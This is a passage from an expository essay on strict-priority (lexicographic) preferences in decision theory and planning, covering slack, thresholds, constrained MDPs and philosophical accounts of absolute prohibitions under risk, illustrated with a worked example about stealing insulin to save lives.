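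A utility function averaged by probability cannot represent this ranking, because it would satisfy continuity, which the ranking violates. Any finite set of policies can still be given numbers that match the ranking, since we can simply number them from worst to best. But no assignment of numbers works for all prospects. For every probability of theft *x*, take one prospect in which nobody dies and another in which somebody does, both with theft probability *x*. The better prospect needs a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two. Gaps for different values of *x* cannot overlap, because every prospect with a lower probability of theft ranks above every prospect with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so each probability would need a different fraction. This is impossible, because we can number all the fractions one by one, but not all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

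### Lists of rewards

Hausner's theorem concerns a single choice between prospects. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends it to agents that act over time, whose outcomes are sequences of events. The paper adds an axiom called memorylessness, under which putting any given event *e* in front of every prospect either leaves all preferences between the prospects unchanged or makes all the prospects equally good. In the second case *e* is terminal, since nothing that follows it matters.

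They prove that the three axioms and memorylessness hold exactly when there is a list of utilities with

*u*(*e* · τ) = *r*(*e*) + Γ(*e*)*u*(τ),

where τ is the sequence of events that follows *e*. This has the same form as Bowling and colleagues' equation for a single reward, but *r*(*e*) is now a list of rewards and Γ(*e*) is a table of multipliers. For two considerations and an event that is not terminal, the equation becomes

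*u*₁(*e* · τ) = *r*₁(*e*) + *a* *u*₁(τ)

*u*₂(*e* · τ) = *r*₂(*e*) + *b* *u*₁(τ) + *c* *u*₂(τ),

where *a* and *c* are above zero and *b* can be any number. The higher consideration may affect the lower one, but no term runs the other way, so no amount of later welfare can make up for a theft.

Hal's problem, with the law ranked first, fits this form. Each theft counts as −1 on the first line and each death as −10 on the second, with *a* = *c* = 1 and *b* = 0. For example, "Steal now" has the list (−1, −5).

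### From "never risk it" to the smallest risk

The general theorem doesn't determine how many levels a ranking needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case that needs exactly two, in which one outcome is "infinitely bad". Under their Safety First axiom, any prospect with some chance of this outcome, however small, is worse than every prospect with no chance of it. They also assume continuity among the safe prospects.

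On its own, Safety First only compares a risky prospect with a safe one, so it can't rank options that are all risky. Adding independence makes it possible to rank them. Suppose one plan has a 0.4 chance of disaster and another has a 0.5 chance. Both contain a 0.4 chance of the same disaster, and independence lets us cancel this shared part. The rest of the first plan is entirely safe, while the rest of the second has a total probability of 0.6, of which 0.1 is disaster, so it carries a one-in-six chance of disaster. Safety First ranks this remainder below the safe one, so the second plan must be worse overall. The same argument works for any two unequal risks. An agent that accepts both axioms must therefore minimise the probability of disaster first and consider other goods only when those probabilities are equal. Someone who regards all risky plans as equally forbidden has to reject independence.

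Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the result with a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one state, the best policy gives up a high reward on the right because the left route is safer. From another, where both routes are equally safe, it goes right for the reward.

The two-level model is less attractive for moral cases because it treats all histories that contain the disaster as equally bad. If theft is the disaster, then once Hal has stolen Carla's insulin, it makes no difference whether she lives or dies. The equation for an ordinary event also multiplies its reward by the probability that the rest of the history is safe, so a good done before a disaster counts for nothing. The general equation, with −1 for a theft and −10 for each death, avoids both results, so it suits a designer who wants the law to come first without ignoring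 what happens to Carla afterwards.

### What the best policies look like

Strict ordering gives up continuity but keeps several useful properties of ordinary Markov decision processes. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem of this type has a single policy that is best from every starting state, needs no randomisation and takes the same action each time the agent returns to a state. A policy is best from every starting state exactly when, in every state, it chooses an action that is best under the strict ordering. When designers instead set limits on some considerations and optimise another, the best policy may need to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. The paper attributes this difference to fixed limits violating independence, which strict priority satisfies.

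The proof assumes that the multipliers *a* and *c* are below 1, so that distant events count for less. But Safety First requires *a* to be 1 for any nonterminal event, because a disaster tomorrow is as bad as one today. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the paper's own safety model. This doesn't affect Hal's dilemma, which ends after two hours. With a fixed horizon, we can work backwards from the last decision, and independence ensures that the best continuation remains best when we add earlier steps.

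### Choosing layer by layer

A planner can find the best policy by filtering actions one consideration at a time. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) describes one such method, lexicographic value iteration. In its strict form, the planner first works out the value of each action on the most important consideration, assuming the best available choices later. In each state it keeps only the actions with the highest value. It then repeats this for each remaining consideration in order, choosing only among the actions it has kept.

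When Hal has a phone and the law is ranked first, the first round removes theft at both decisions and leaves waiting and phoning. The second round starts from the last hour, where phoning is worth −5 and waiting is worth −6, so he phones. At the start, waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8 and phoning is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−5) = −7.5, so he phones then too.

Wray and colleagues think a strict order is often too rigid, because it rules out accepting even a tiny extra risk in return for a large saving. They therefore allow slack, a permitted shortfall δ from the best possible value on a higher consideration. At each step, the filter keeps every action that falls short of the best by no more than η. These shortfalls add up over time, so η has to be smaller than δ. If each step counts only γ times as much as the one before, the total shortfall is at most η + γη + γ²η + …, which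 equals η/(1 − γ). Setting η = (1 − γ)δ keeps this total within δ. If γ is 0.9, η is a tenth of δ.

They tested the method on maps of parts of ten American cities, using a simulated car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. An attentive driver puts travel time first and accepts an expected delay of up to ten seconds to spend more of the journey on roads where the car can drive itself. A tired driver puts avoiding fatigue first. In an example from Boston, the attentive driver gets a more direct route and the tired driver gets a longer one with more automated driving. On the New York map, the planner took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 14,500 for a weighted sum.

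Letting the order depend on the state partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik, who objected that no fixed order of values suits every case. In a finite problem, a large enough weight can reproduce one fixed order, but Wray and colleagues construct an example, with different orders in different states, where no set of fixed weights selects the best policy. However, letting the order vary means that the driver's priorities change along the way. In their analysis, each group of states with its own order is like a player in a game, and the planner's policy is an equilibrium, so no group could do better by changing its own choices alone. An attentive driver may still plan a route that the same driver, once tired, would rather not follow.

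### What slack breaks

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines slack for whole policies instead of single actions. We start with all policies and keep those within a tolerance ε₁ of the best on the highest consideration. From those, we keep the policies within ε₂ of the best on the next consideration, and so on. Filtering policies this way can give a different answer from filtering actions.

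If Hal puts the law first and allows a slack of 0.4 in the probability of law-breaking, the policies "wait, then steal" and "wait twice" both qualify, and "wait, then steal" ranks first because its welfare is higher (−8 against −8.4). But if Hal survives the hour, the probability of law-breaking is 1 if he steals and 0 if he waits. This difference exceeds the slack, so he waits, abandoning the policy he ranked first at the start. Filtering individual actions instead of whole policies avoids this reversal. If the slack is divided equally between the two steps, Hal has 0.2 at each, which is never enough for a theft, so he plans to wait twice and does so, without ever using the slack he was given.

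Miura, Wray and Zilberstein describe this problem in general terms in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. Filtering actions restricts the agent too much, and the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the slack. That policy may also need to randomise. In their example, one road has a penalty of 0 on the main objective and 1 on the other, while a second road has penalties of 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that cannot randomise must take the first road and incur a penalty of 1 on the lower objective. An agent that takes the second road with probability 0.3 stays within the slack and lowers that penalty to 0.7 on average. Finding the best policy that does not randomise is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Miura and colleagues instead allow randomisation and solve a series of problems,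 each with a limit on every higher objective.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) argue in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the slack the filtering method can allow without losing its guarantees is generally too small to express what users want. Some designers have ignored this limit and still found the results useful.

Slack can also make the choice between two policies depend on whether a third is available. Suppose the slack is 0.7 and Hal can choose only between "steal now" and "wait, then steal". The lower probability of law-breaking is 0.4, so the limit is 1.1 and both policies are acceptable. Hal chooses "steal now" for its higher welfare. If "wait twice" becomes available, the lowest probability falls to 0, the limit falls to 0.7, and "steal now" is no longer acceptable. Hal then chooses "wait, then steal". Comparing each policy with the best one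 available therefore doesn't give a fixed ranking.

### Avoiding harm before doing good

In planning, the order of considerations often follows from the task, as when a car must avoid collisions before it saves time. Someone proposing a moral theory, however, has to defend the order they choose. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) puts avoiding harm before doing good, so that an agent cannot use harm as a means to a greater good.

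In their model, the designer labels each moral value as positive, like honesty, negative, like greed, or neutral. Each step of a history promotes a value (1), demotes it (−1) or has no bearing on it (0). Promoting a negative value causes harm, and demoting one repairs harm. The agent first chooses the policies with the lowest expected total of

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired,

where ε is between 0 and 1. Among these it chooses the policies that do the most good, with a similar penalty for undoing good that the agent has done. The ε term means that repair never fully cancels a harm. Without it, an agent that caused harm and then repaired all of it would score the same as one that had caused none.

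Their example compares three policies. Red causes two harms and three goods. Green causes two harms and two goods but repairs one harm, and blue causes one harm and two goods. The harm scores are 2 for red, 1 + ε for green and 1 for blue, so blue comes first and red comes last even though it does the most good. The same formula treats compensation plausibly in Hal's case. It ranks a theft he later compensates for above one he doesn't, but below no theft. Coleman and Feinberg would want more, since they think taking the insulin and paying for it is not wrong at all.

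To apply the order to Hal's case, someone must first decide which events count as harm that Hal causes. If his own death while waiting isn't one of them, "wait twice" causes no harm and comes first. If we count theft, Hal's death and Carla's death as one harm each, the expected totals are 1.5 for "steal now", 1.2 for "wait, then steal" and 0.84 for "wait twice", so "wait twice" still comes first. But this second result assumes that a theft is as bad as a death. Stojanovski and colleagues give all values the same importance and leave a hierarchy among them to future work. The strict order applies only between harm and good, and within each level the model adds up the harms or goods.

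### Recent uses

Recent work on planning has extended strict priority to considerations that don't add up over time. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) have a robot minimise the worst single event on its route first, then the total cost. The usual backward calculation fails because the worst event of the whole journey may already have happened, so they add the worst cost so far to the description of each state. But then the robot may go round in circles without ever reaching its goal, because once it has incurred a high cost, further steps that cost no more don't count against it on the top consideration. Setting a fixed horizon solves this problem.

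Slack can help limit damage that a designer failed to foresee. In Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's approach, an agent uses feedback to learn a penalty for harmful side effects, then gives up a limited amount of performance on its main task to reduce them.

Learning agents with a continuous range of actions can't list the actions and filter them, so they need a different method. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the direction in which to adjust the policy to improve each objective. For a car changing lanes, the objectives might be avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and controlling speed, in that order. The method then considers only adjustments that don't worsen any higher objective, at least for small steps, and picks the one closest to the lowest objective's direction. Sometimes the only such adjustment is zero, and learning stalls. To prevent this, the algorithm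 often trains on only the top few objectives, with the number chosen at random, and drops the lowest of these whenever it can't find a nonzero adjustment.

A similar issue arises in training language models, since a short answer is of little use if it is wrong. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, put correctness first, the quality of the reasoning second and conciseness third. They start with specialist models, each trained for one or more of these objectives. When the model in training answers a mathematics problem, the method checks the objectives in order and corrects the model using the specialist for the first one the answer fails. A correct answer fails on reasoning if its reasoning is worse than the average for the model's answers to the same problem. An answer that passes every check leaves the model essentially unchanged. The method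 also removes any part of a specialist's correction that conflicts with a higher-priority objective.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks. With two specialists, the model kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 46.9 per cent of the gain in conciseness. With four specialists and a longer list of objectives, it kept about 90 per cent of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, against about 57 per cent for the next best method. They call the method a "local supervision heuristic" and don't claim that the trained model is the best possible under a strict order. Conciseness often counts because the method judges each answer separately, and many answers are correct.

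### Why lower considerations rarely count

The main objection to strict priority is that policies under uncertainty seldom tie on the top consideration. Their expected values on it usually differ at least slightly, and then the lower considerations have no effect on the ranking. For example, a car that puts safety strictly first can nearly always reduce its risk of a collision by driving a little slower, so journey time almost never affects its choice, and the safest plan may be to stay parked.

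Hausner's theorem makes the objection harder to avoid. Each level of the list is a probability-weighted average, so only a small fraction of all prospects tie with a given prospect on the top level. A rule that makes ties common among risky prospects must violate completeness, transitivity or independence.

The objection is weaker when the top consideration has a natural limit that several policies can reach. All lawful plans tie at a zero probability of law-breaking, which is why Hal's welfare decided between waiting and phoning. But such ties require options with exactly zero risk. Nearly all plans carry some risk of killing someone, so a ban on causing death would leave fewer ties than a ban on theft.

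Designers can create more ties with a threshold above which improvement no longer counts. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a traveller who, under slack, accepts any journey up to 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible one and, under a threshold, accepts any journey of up to 30 minutes. A threshold doesn't move when new options appear, so whether two policies tie doesn't depend on a third. But it doesn't ensure consistency over time. If Hal regards any probability of law-breaking up to 0.5 as good enough, "wait, then steal" ties with "wait twice" on the law and wins on welfare. An hour later, stealing would break the law with probability 1, which exceeds the threshold. The table shows what Hal does under each version of the rule, with the law first and only the original three policies available.

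| Rule | Best plan at the start | Choice after surviving an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Wait twice | Wait |
| Slack of 0.4 on whole policies | Wait, then steal | Wait |
| Slack of 0.2 on each action | Wait twice | Wait |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Wait, then steal | Wait |

The same problem affects learning. The usual equation for working backwards from later values does not hold with thresholds, so learning algorithms built on it lose their guarantees. Tercan and Prabhu found that such algorithms fail on a common type of task, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. They proposed adjusting the policy directly. Qiu and colleagues later took a similar approach.

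A coarser scale can also create ties, depending on where we apply it. Stojanovski and colleagues score each step as 1, 0 or −1, but ties remain rare because the expected totals can take almost any value once chance is involved. Sorting the probabilities into bands, such as "unlikely" and "likely", does produce ties, but it ignores large differences within a band and lets a tiny difference across a boundary outweigh any amount of welfare. Bands also fail over time, as thresholds do, because the theft in "wait, then steal" goes from unlikely to certain.

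Thresholds and bands also reintroduce the trade-offs that strict priority was meant to exclude. With a threshold of 0.5, Hal accepts a 40 per cent chance of committing a theft in return for 0.4 units of expected utility, which is worth no more than a 4 per cent chance of saving one life. A fairly modest penalty for theft would have ruled out this trade-off.

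## Absolute prohibitions when outcomes are uncertain

Putting the law strictly first leaves open what the law requires when an act only might break it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, many debates in ethics assume that agents know exactly what their acts will do. Without that assumption, "never break the law" has at least three readings:

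- The ban rules out every policy with any chance of breaking the law.
- The ban rules out every policy whose chance of breaking the law is above some threshold, such as 5 per cent.
- The agent must make the chance of breaking the law as small as possible, and may consider other things only when policies tie.

For Hal, the first and last readings both lead to "wait twice", the only policy with no chance of theft. A threshold of 0.5 also permits "wait, then steal", which Hal would abandon after an hour. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers another reading, in which the ban covers only violations that are certain to occur. It would forbid Hal from stealing now but not from planning to steal later. Since almost nothing is certain, it would hardly ever apply.

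Few options are entirely safe, and the first and last readings differ when none is. Huemer notes that anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. The first reading makes the drive wrong however small the risk, while the last allows it only if no alternative carries a smaller risk. The Safety First axiom, combined with independence, leads to the last reading.

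### A yes-or-no record

The first reading is the one behind the yes-or-no record of Kolker and colleagues, in which any chance of a violation marks the whole policy. The planner works out the mark backwards from the horizon. If the policy's act in state *s* at time *t* is *a*, then

mark(*s*, *t*) = yes if, for some *s*′ with *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) > 0, the step to *s*′ breaks the law or mark(*s*′, *t* + 1) = yes.

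Under "wait, then steal", Hal's situation in the second hour gets a mark because he steals then. Waiting leads to that situation with probability 0.4, and any probability above zero is enough to give the start a mark too. The start also gets a mark under "steal now", where the theft is certain.

The rule therefore ignores the size of the probability. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith describes a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which carry risks of a deadly reaction of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Clearly the doctor should give the third. Smith uses the case to argue against assigning death an infinite disutility, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, which makes the three medicines equally bad. Recording only whether a medicine could cause death also ranks them equally, so if cost were the next consideration,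 the doctor would give the cheapest one.

The rule also ignores the number of violations. Once Hal has taken the insulin, taking Carla's television as well doesn't change his record, so any slight benefit from the television would be reason enough to take it. This can happen even if he never commits the first theft, because a plan that includes a possible theft tomorrow already counts as a violation, and adding a theft today doesn't count further against it.

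### How a remote risk switches off the ban

Together, these two features make the ranking fail over time. Suppose Hal is still on his way home from the accident. With probability 0.01, a flood will close the road and he will have to trespass on a farm to get home, which harms nobody. Otherwise, the road will be clear. Either way, he then faces the choice about Carla's insulin, with the same chances as before.

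Every plan Hal can make on the road includes the possible trespass, so the plans all tie on the law and he chooses between them on welfare. Stealing on arrival has an expected utility of −5, against −8.4 for waiting twice, so Hal plans to steal. Then the road turns out to be clear, as it does 99 times in 100. Waiting twice now involves no chance of law-breaking, while stealing still does, so Hal waits. He has dropped the plan he ranked first, although his values haven't changed and nothing surprising has happened.

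A flood with a probability of one in a billion would have had the same effect, as would a risk of breaking any other law. The ranking violates independence, because mixing the same small chance of a trespass into both stealing and waiting reverses their order.

On the any-chance reading, a policy breaks the ban if it has any chance of leading to a violation. If every policy has some such chance, the ban can't affect how policies rank against each other, and a ranking with welfare as the second priority depends on welfare alone. Philosophers usually have the opposite worry about this reading, that it forbids too much.

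One repair is to ignore very small risks, an idea that Smith develops from work by Chad Lee-Stronach. If Hal treats a 1 per cent chance of a flood as zero, only the plans that include a theft get a mark, and he plans to wait. But we can divide the same risk into smaller ones. The flood might force Hal across any of a hundred farms, each with probability 0.0001, and a rule that discards each possibility separately could discard a large risk piece by piece. Smith accepts that ignoring small risks can destabilise decision theory, and proposes choosing which to ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

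Another fix is to mark each history instead of the whole policy, and then minimise the probability of a marked history. Hal could also minimise the expected number of breaches. The table compares these rules, each with welfare as the second priority.

| Record for the law | Best plan on the road | Expected utility of the plan | Choice if the road is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark for the whole policy | Steal, flood or no flood | −5 | Wait |
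| Probability of at least one breach | Steal if it floods, otherwise wait | −8.366 | Wait |
| Expected number of breaches | Wait, flood or no flood | −8.4 | Wait |

Both alternatives remove the reversal. The middle rule still gives theft no weight after a trespass, but only in the histories where Hal has actually trespassed. It also requires him to remember the trespass, whereas counting breaches does not. If he followed the middle rule but started a new record at his front door, he would wait after a flood too, contrary to his plan.

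### The two skiers

Most people probably find it natural to read an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent as forbidding any act whose risk of doing so exceeds some threshold, since this lets us drive to the airport but not fire a gun into a crowd. One objection is that any threshold seems arbitrary. It is hard to explain why the limit should be 0.1 per cent and not 0.2.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a more serious problem. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory lets you kill a skier who is attacking others on purpose but absolutely forbids killing an innocent one who is unaware of the danger. You don't know which kind either skier is. Each has the same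 probability *p* of being innocent, independently of the other.

Suppose that the threshold is 5 per cent and *p* is 4 per cent. Either shot on its own passes. If you fire both, the probability that you kill at least one innocent person is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p* − *p*² = 0.08 − 0.0016 = 0.0784,

or 7.84 per cent, which is over the limit. So you may shoot the first skier and you may shoot the second, but you may not shoot both.

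A defender of thresholds can reply that we should judge each shot separately, but then whether you may shoot both skiers depends on how many bullets you use, which surely can't matter. Two separate shots would each be permissible, while hitting both skiers with one bullet would be a single act with a 7.84 per cent risk, which the threshold forbids.

Huemer turns the problem into a general principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire alone makes the bomb safe but cutting both sets it off. They don't exclude the case of the skiers, because shooting one has no effect on what happens if you shoot the other.

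The same difficulty affects goods that take strict priority over other goods. Huemer criticizes a view suggested by the philosopher Derek Parfit, on which no quantity of lesser benefits can make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two artists each need $10,000 to go on working. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Each gift is a mistake when considered alone, because the money would do more good for people in poverty. But the combined chance from both gifts passes the threshold, so no amount of help for the poor can outweigh them.

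Huemer concludes that we should give up infinite weights. If a violation that is sure to happen gives us a reason of finite weight *W* against an act, a violation with probability *p* gives us a reason of weight *p* × *W*. This is the same as the penalty for theft in a weighted sum, and it permits the theft when enough is at stake, so people who want to keep an absolute ban need a different approach.

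### Limiting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argue that because rights belong to individuals, what matters is the risk that you violate a particular person's rights, not the risk that you violate somebody's. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, because each faces a 4 per cent risk of being wrongly killed however many others you shoot at. The reply also allows for criminal courts, which are nearly certain to punish some innocent people over the years but may expose each individual to only a small risk.

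The original problem returns if both risks fall on the same person. Two independent 4 per cent risks of violating one person's rights again combine to give a 7.84 per cent risk. In Hal's case, Carla is the only person he might steal from, so a limit on the risk to each owner is the same as a limit on the total risk of theft, and it fails over time in the same way.

A limit on the risk to each person has worse results when the risk is spread over many people. Huemer describes a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it would take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are civilians. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians,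 and destroy it. If the rule forbids only acts with more than a 10 per cent chance of killing any particular innocent person, it forbids only the shooting. A soldier who had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city would then have to destroy the city.

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) gives an example with even smaller individual risks. If you drive to a sports shop, your car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. The risk to any particular person is about one in 7 billion, far less than the risk of accidentally killing a passenger on an ordinary drive. No reasonable limit on the risk to each person would forbid the trip, yet going is plainly wrong.

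These cases count heavily against the proposal as a complete rule. Concentrating a risk on one person may still make it worse, but the total number of likely victims has to matter too.

### Letting the value of lives level off

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) explains why absolutists have struggled to state their view in terms of value. They want good consequences to justify a small risk of violating a duty but never a large one. Yet if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, it seems a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk.

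This no longer follows if the value of good consequences has a ceiling. Each further life saved adds some value, but less than the one before, and the disutility of violating the ban is greater than the ceiling. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) uses this idea to defend absolutism within ordinary expected utility theory, and *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (Black 2020) takes a similar approach. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100, and killing an innocent person counts −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify any risk below 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 per cent. The threshold now follows from how serious the violation is and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

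A ceiling on the total value of lives also changes an earlier conclusion. If every life adds the same amount, no finite penalty for stealing can explain why someone would refuse to steal however many lives were at stake. With the ceiling, any penalty above it explains that refusal.

To see what happens to the skiers, we need a definite function. Let saving *n* lives be worth

*V*(*n*) = 100*n* ÷ (*n* + 10),

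which rises towards 100 without reaching it. Saving ten people is worth 50, and a 4 per cent risk of killing an innocent person costs 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, so shooting one skier is better than doing nothing by 10. Saving twenty people is worth only 66.7, while two shots cost 80, so shooting both is worse than doing nothing by 13.3. You should therefore shoot one skier and let the other go. The answer is the same with one bullet or two, and it respects Huemer's principle, because the second shot isn't right if you have already fired the first.

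On this view, ten people die in the second avalanche because you have already saved ten others from the first. If you had met only the second skier, you would have fired. This is a major drawback for a view that is supposed to take individuals seriously. Smith makes the same objection to a similar treatment of headaches, which has to value different people's wellbeing differently.

A ceiling also makes the agent extremely cautious once a lot of good is within reach. Under the function above, saving 90 people for certain is worth 90. An 89 per cent chance of saving a billion is worth just under 89, so the agent should save the 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this kind of risk aversion among the drawbacks of bounded utility, along with a tendency to take wild gambles when things are near their worst. Other functions would give different figures, but any function with a ceiling has some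 version of the problem.

The approach gives a ranking that holds over time because it maximises the expected utility of whole histories. In Hal's case, the two possible deaths have a combined disutility of 20, so a penalty of 25 for theft would make the prohibition absolute in the required sense. Hal would never commit a certain theft to save both lives. But he would accept a 10 per cent chance of committing a theft for any gain in expected utility above 2.5. The approach therefore does not represent the view that even a small risk of theft is too much.

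### Risk as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum rejects the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that a moral theory must treat risk as a probability to multiply by a value or compare with a limit. On Tenenbaum's account, prohibitions apply to intentional acts, and what a person knows helps determine which acts are open to them.

Suppose you promised your wife you would do something and, through no fault of your own, you can't remember what. The most likely possibility is that you promised to buy yogurt, but even that is not very likely. A theory that maximised the expected number of kept promises would require you to buy it. Tenenbaum thinks you have no such duty. You should find out what you promised, and if that is impossible, you can no longer intentionally keep the promise, though you may still owe her an apology.

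Risking the violation of a prohibition is a different kind of act from violating it, and has its own rules. A theory might forbid killing, allow endangering someone's life only for a very significant good, and allow trivial risks for small goods. Tenenbaum doubts that probabilities alone separate these categories. A terrible shot who is also a poor driver might be more likely to kill a person by giving them a lift than by firing at them from ten metres away, but only the shooting counts as endangering them. Treating risky acts as separate kinds also fits the thought that recklessness can wrong people even when they escape unharmed.

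In the skier case, the rule is that you may shoot only if you know that the skier is attacking on purpose. There are no probabilities to add up, so two permissible shots can't together exceed a limit. Tenenbaum admits that relying on knowledge raises a related problem. A soldier may know of each target in turn that it is an enemy fighter, and also know that in a long enough war he will eventually kill a civilian by mistake. No single shot is wrong, but going to war, judged as a whole, looks forbidden because he doesn't know that he will kill only fighters.

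Tenenbaum argues that the answer depends on the kind of series. Some series amount to a single dangerous act carried out in steps. Firing a six-chambered revolver loaded with four bullets at someone has a 66.7 per cent chance of discharging a bullet. Firing six such revolvers with one bullet each has a 66.5 per cent chance of discharging at least one, and is no more acceptable. But setting up a court system is a different kind of act from conducting a trial, and declaring war is different from firing a shot, so different rules may apply to each. Tenenbaum therefore accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible, and regards this as an advantage of the theory.

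The account is an attractive description of how people think about risk, but it leaves open which series count as one act. It may also bring back the weighing of probabilities. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, the owner of a llama knows that it won't spit at a child, then learns that llama saliva would leave the child in agony for life. Tenenbaum suggests that the owner no longer knows that the llama won't spit, although the evidence about the llama hasn't changed. If knowledge requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater, a critic can reasonably say that the account still trades off the stakes against the probability.

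### Acts, plans and whole lives

Tenenbaum's focus on acts suggests a better way to treat Hal's theft. The theft in "wait, then steal" is uncertain only because Hal may die first, and he will know the act is theft when he commits it. A ban on such acts can remove them from his options at every decision, before he compares anything else. If every available act breaks the law, as when the road floods, the ban removes none of them.

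While on the road, Hal then plans to wait whether or not it floods, and he keeps to the plan. The ranking holds over time because which acts are available in a state doesn't depend on how likely that state was at the start. This type of ban also differs from minimising the number of violations. If stealing a phone today would prevent Hal from committing two thefts tomorrow, minimising would require him to steal it. Many defenders of absolute bans would reject this requirement, since they think you should not lie even to prevent several other lies.

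Checking acts individually is also quick. Under the deontological principle of Lindner and colleagues, a plan with 20 acts needs only 20 checks. But some harms come from acts in combination. If an agent puts two lethal doses of poison in a drink, leaving out either dose would not save the victim, so neither would count as responsible under a test that removes one act at a time.

Lindner and colleagues therefore define their "do-no-harm" principle for whole plans. A plan is permissible only if every harm in its final state would still occur if any combination of its acts were left out. Leaving out both doses saves the victim, so the plan fails. This test is much harder to carry out, because a plan with 20 acts has more than a million subsets. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

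If we apply the principle to Hal's histories one at a time, Carla's death for lack of insulin counts against the theft, since she would have lived if he had done nothing. His own death while waiting doesn't count against waiting. But the plans in Lindner and colleagues' model involve no chance, so the principle doesn't cover cases where leaving out an act would only make a harm less likely.

For risks of that sort, a defender of thresholds could limit the total risk of a whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal courts. Suppose that the limit on punishing an innocent person is 5 per cent, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. Even under this extremely cautious standard, if every conviction carried that risk, the 1,026th would take the total risk over the limit, and the courts would have to close. A million such convictions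 would punish about 50 innocent people.

A limit on each person's lifetime total risk has stranger results. A juror who once helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would have about 1.04 per cent left under a 5 per cent limit. In the next trial this juror would need almost 99 per cent certainty of guilt, while a new juror on the same case would need 95 per cent. If the limit also covered risks taken by other people, the standard of proof would rise with every trial held anywhere. If the lifetime record showed only whether a person had ever broken the prohibition, someone who stole once in youth would never be bound by it again.

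A ban on known violations works best when it applies to each act. Extending it to acts that only risk a violation, such as driving to the airport, would rule out almost everything people do. Anyone who permits some of these acts has to decide how much risk is acceptable and over what period to add it up.

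## Setting limits and optimising within them

A planner can settle both questions by capping the total risk of a whole policy and then choosing the best policy under the cap. Planning researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions and probabilities, but more than one reward function. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, defines the task as

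maximise *V*₀(π) subject to *V*₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, *V*ₙ(π) ≥ θₙ,

where *V*ᵢ(π) is the expected total of reward *i* under policy π, and each θ is a limit that the designer chooses. For something bad, such as law-breaking, the limit is a maximum instead of a minimum. One of Szepesvári's examples is a government that has to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

A limit differs from a weight because no gain in welfare can justify exceeding it. It also differs from strict priority because reducing a risk that is already below the limit does not improve a policy's ranking.

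### An allowance for theft

Suppose Hal caps the probability of law-breaking at 0.4 and maximises expected utility under that cap. "Steal now" breaks the law with probability 1, so it doesn't qualify. The other two policies do qualify. Unless Hal draws lots, he chooses "wait, then steal", because its expected utility is −8 and the other policy's is −8.4. But the cap fails over time in the same way as a threshold. If Hal survives the first hour, the cap forbids the theft, so he keeps waiting.

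Hal can avoid this reversal by carrying forward the unused part of the cap instead of applying the original figure again. In the 60 per cent of cases where he dies in the first hour, he steals nothing, so the whole allowance is left for the 40 per cent where he lives. More generally, suppose the agent has used none of the cap *q* so far and had a probability *p* of reaching its present situation. If the plan would have used up *u* of the cap in histories that can no longer happen, the remaining allowance is

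(*q* − *u*) ÷ *p*.

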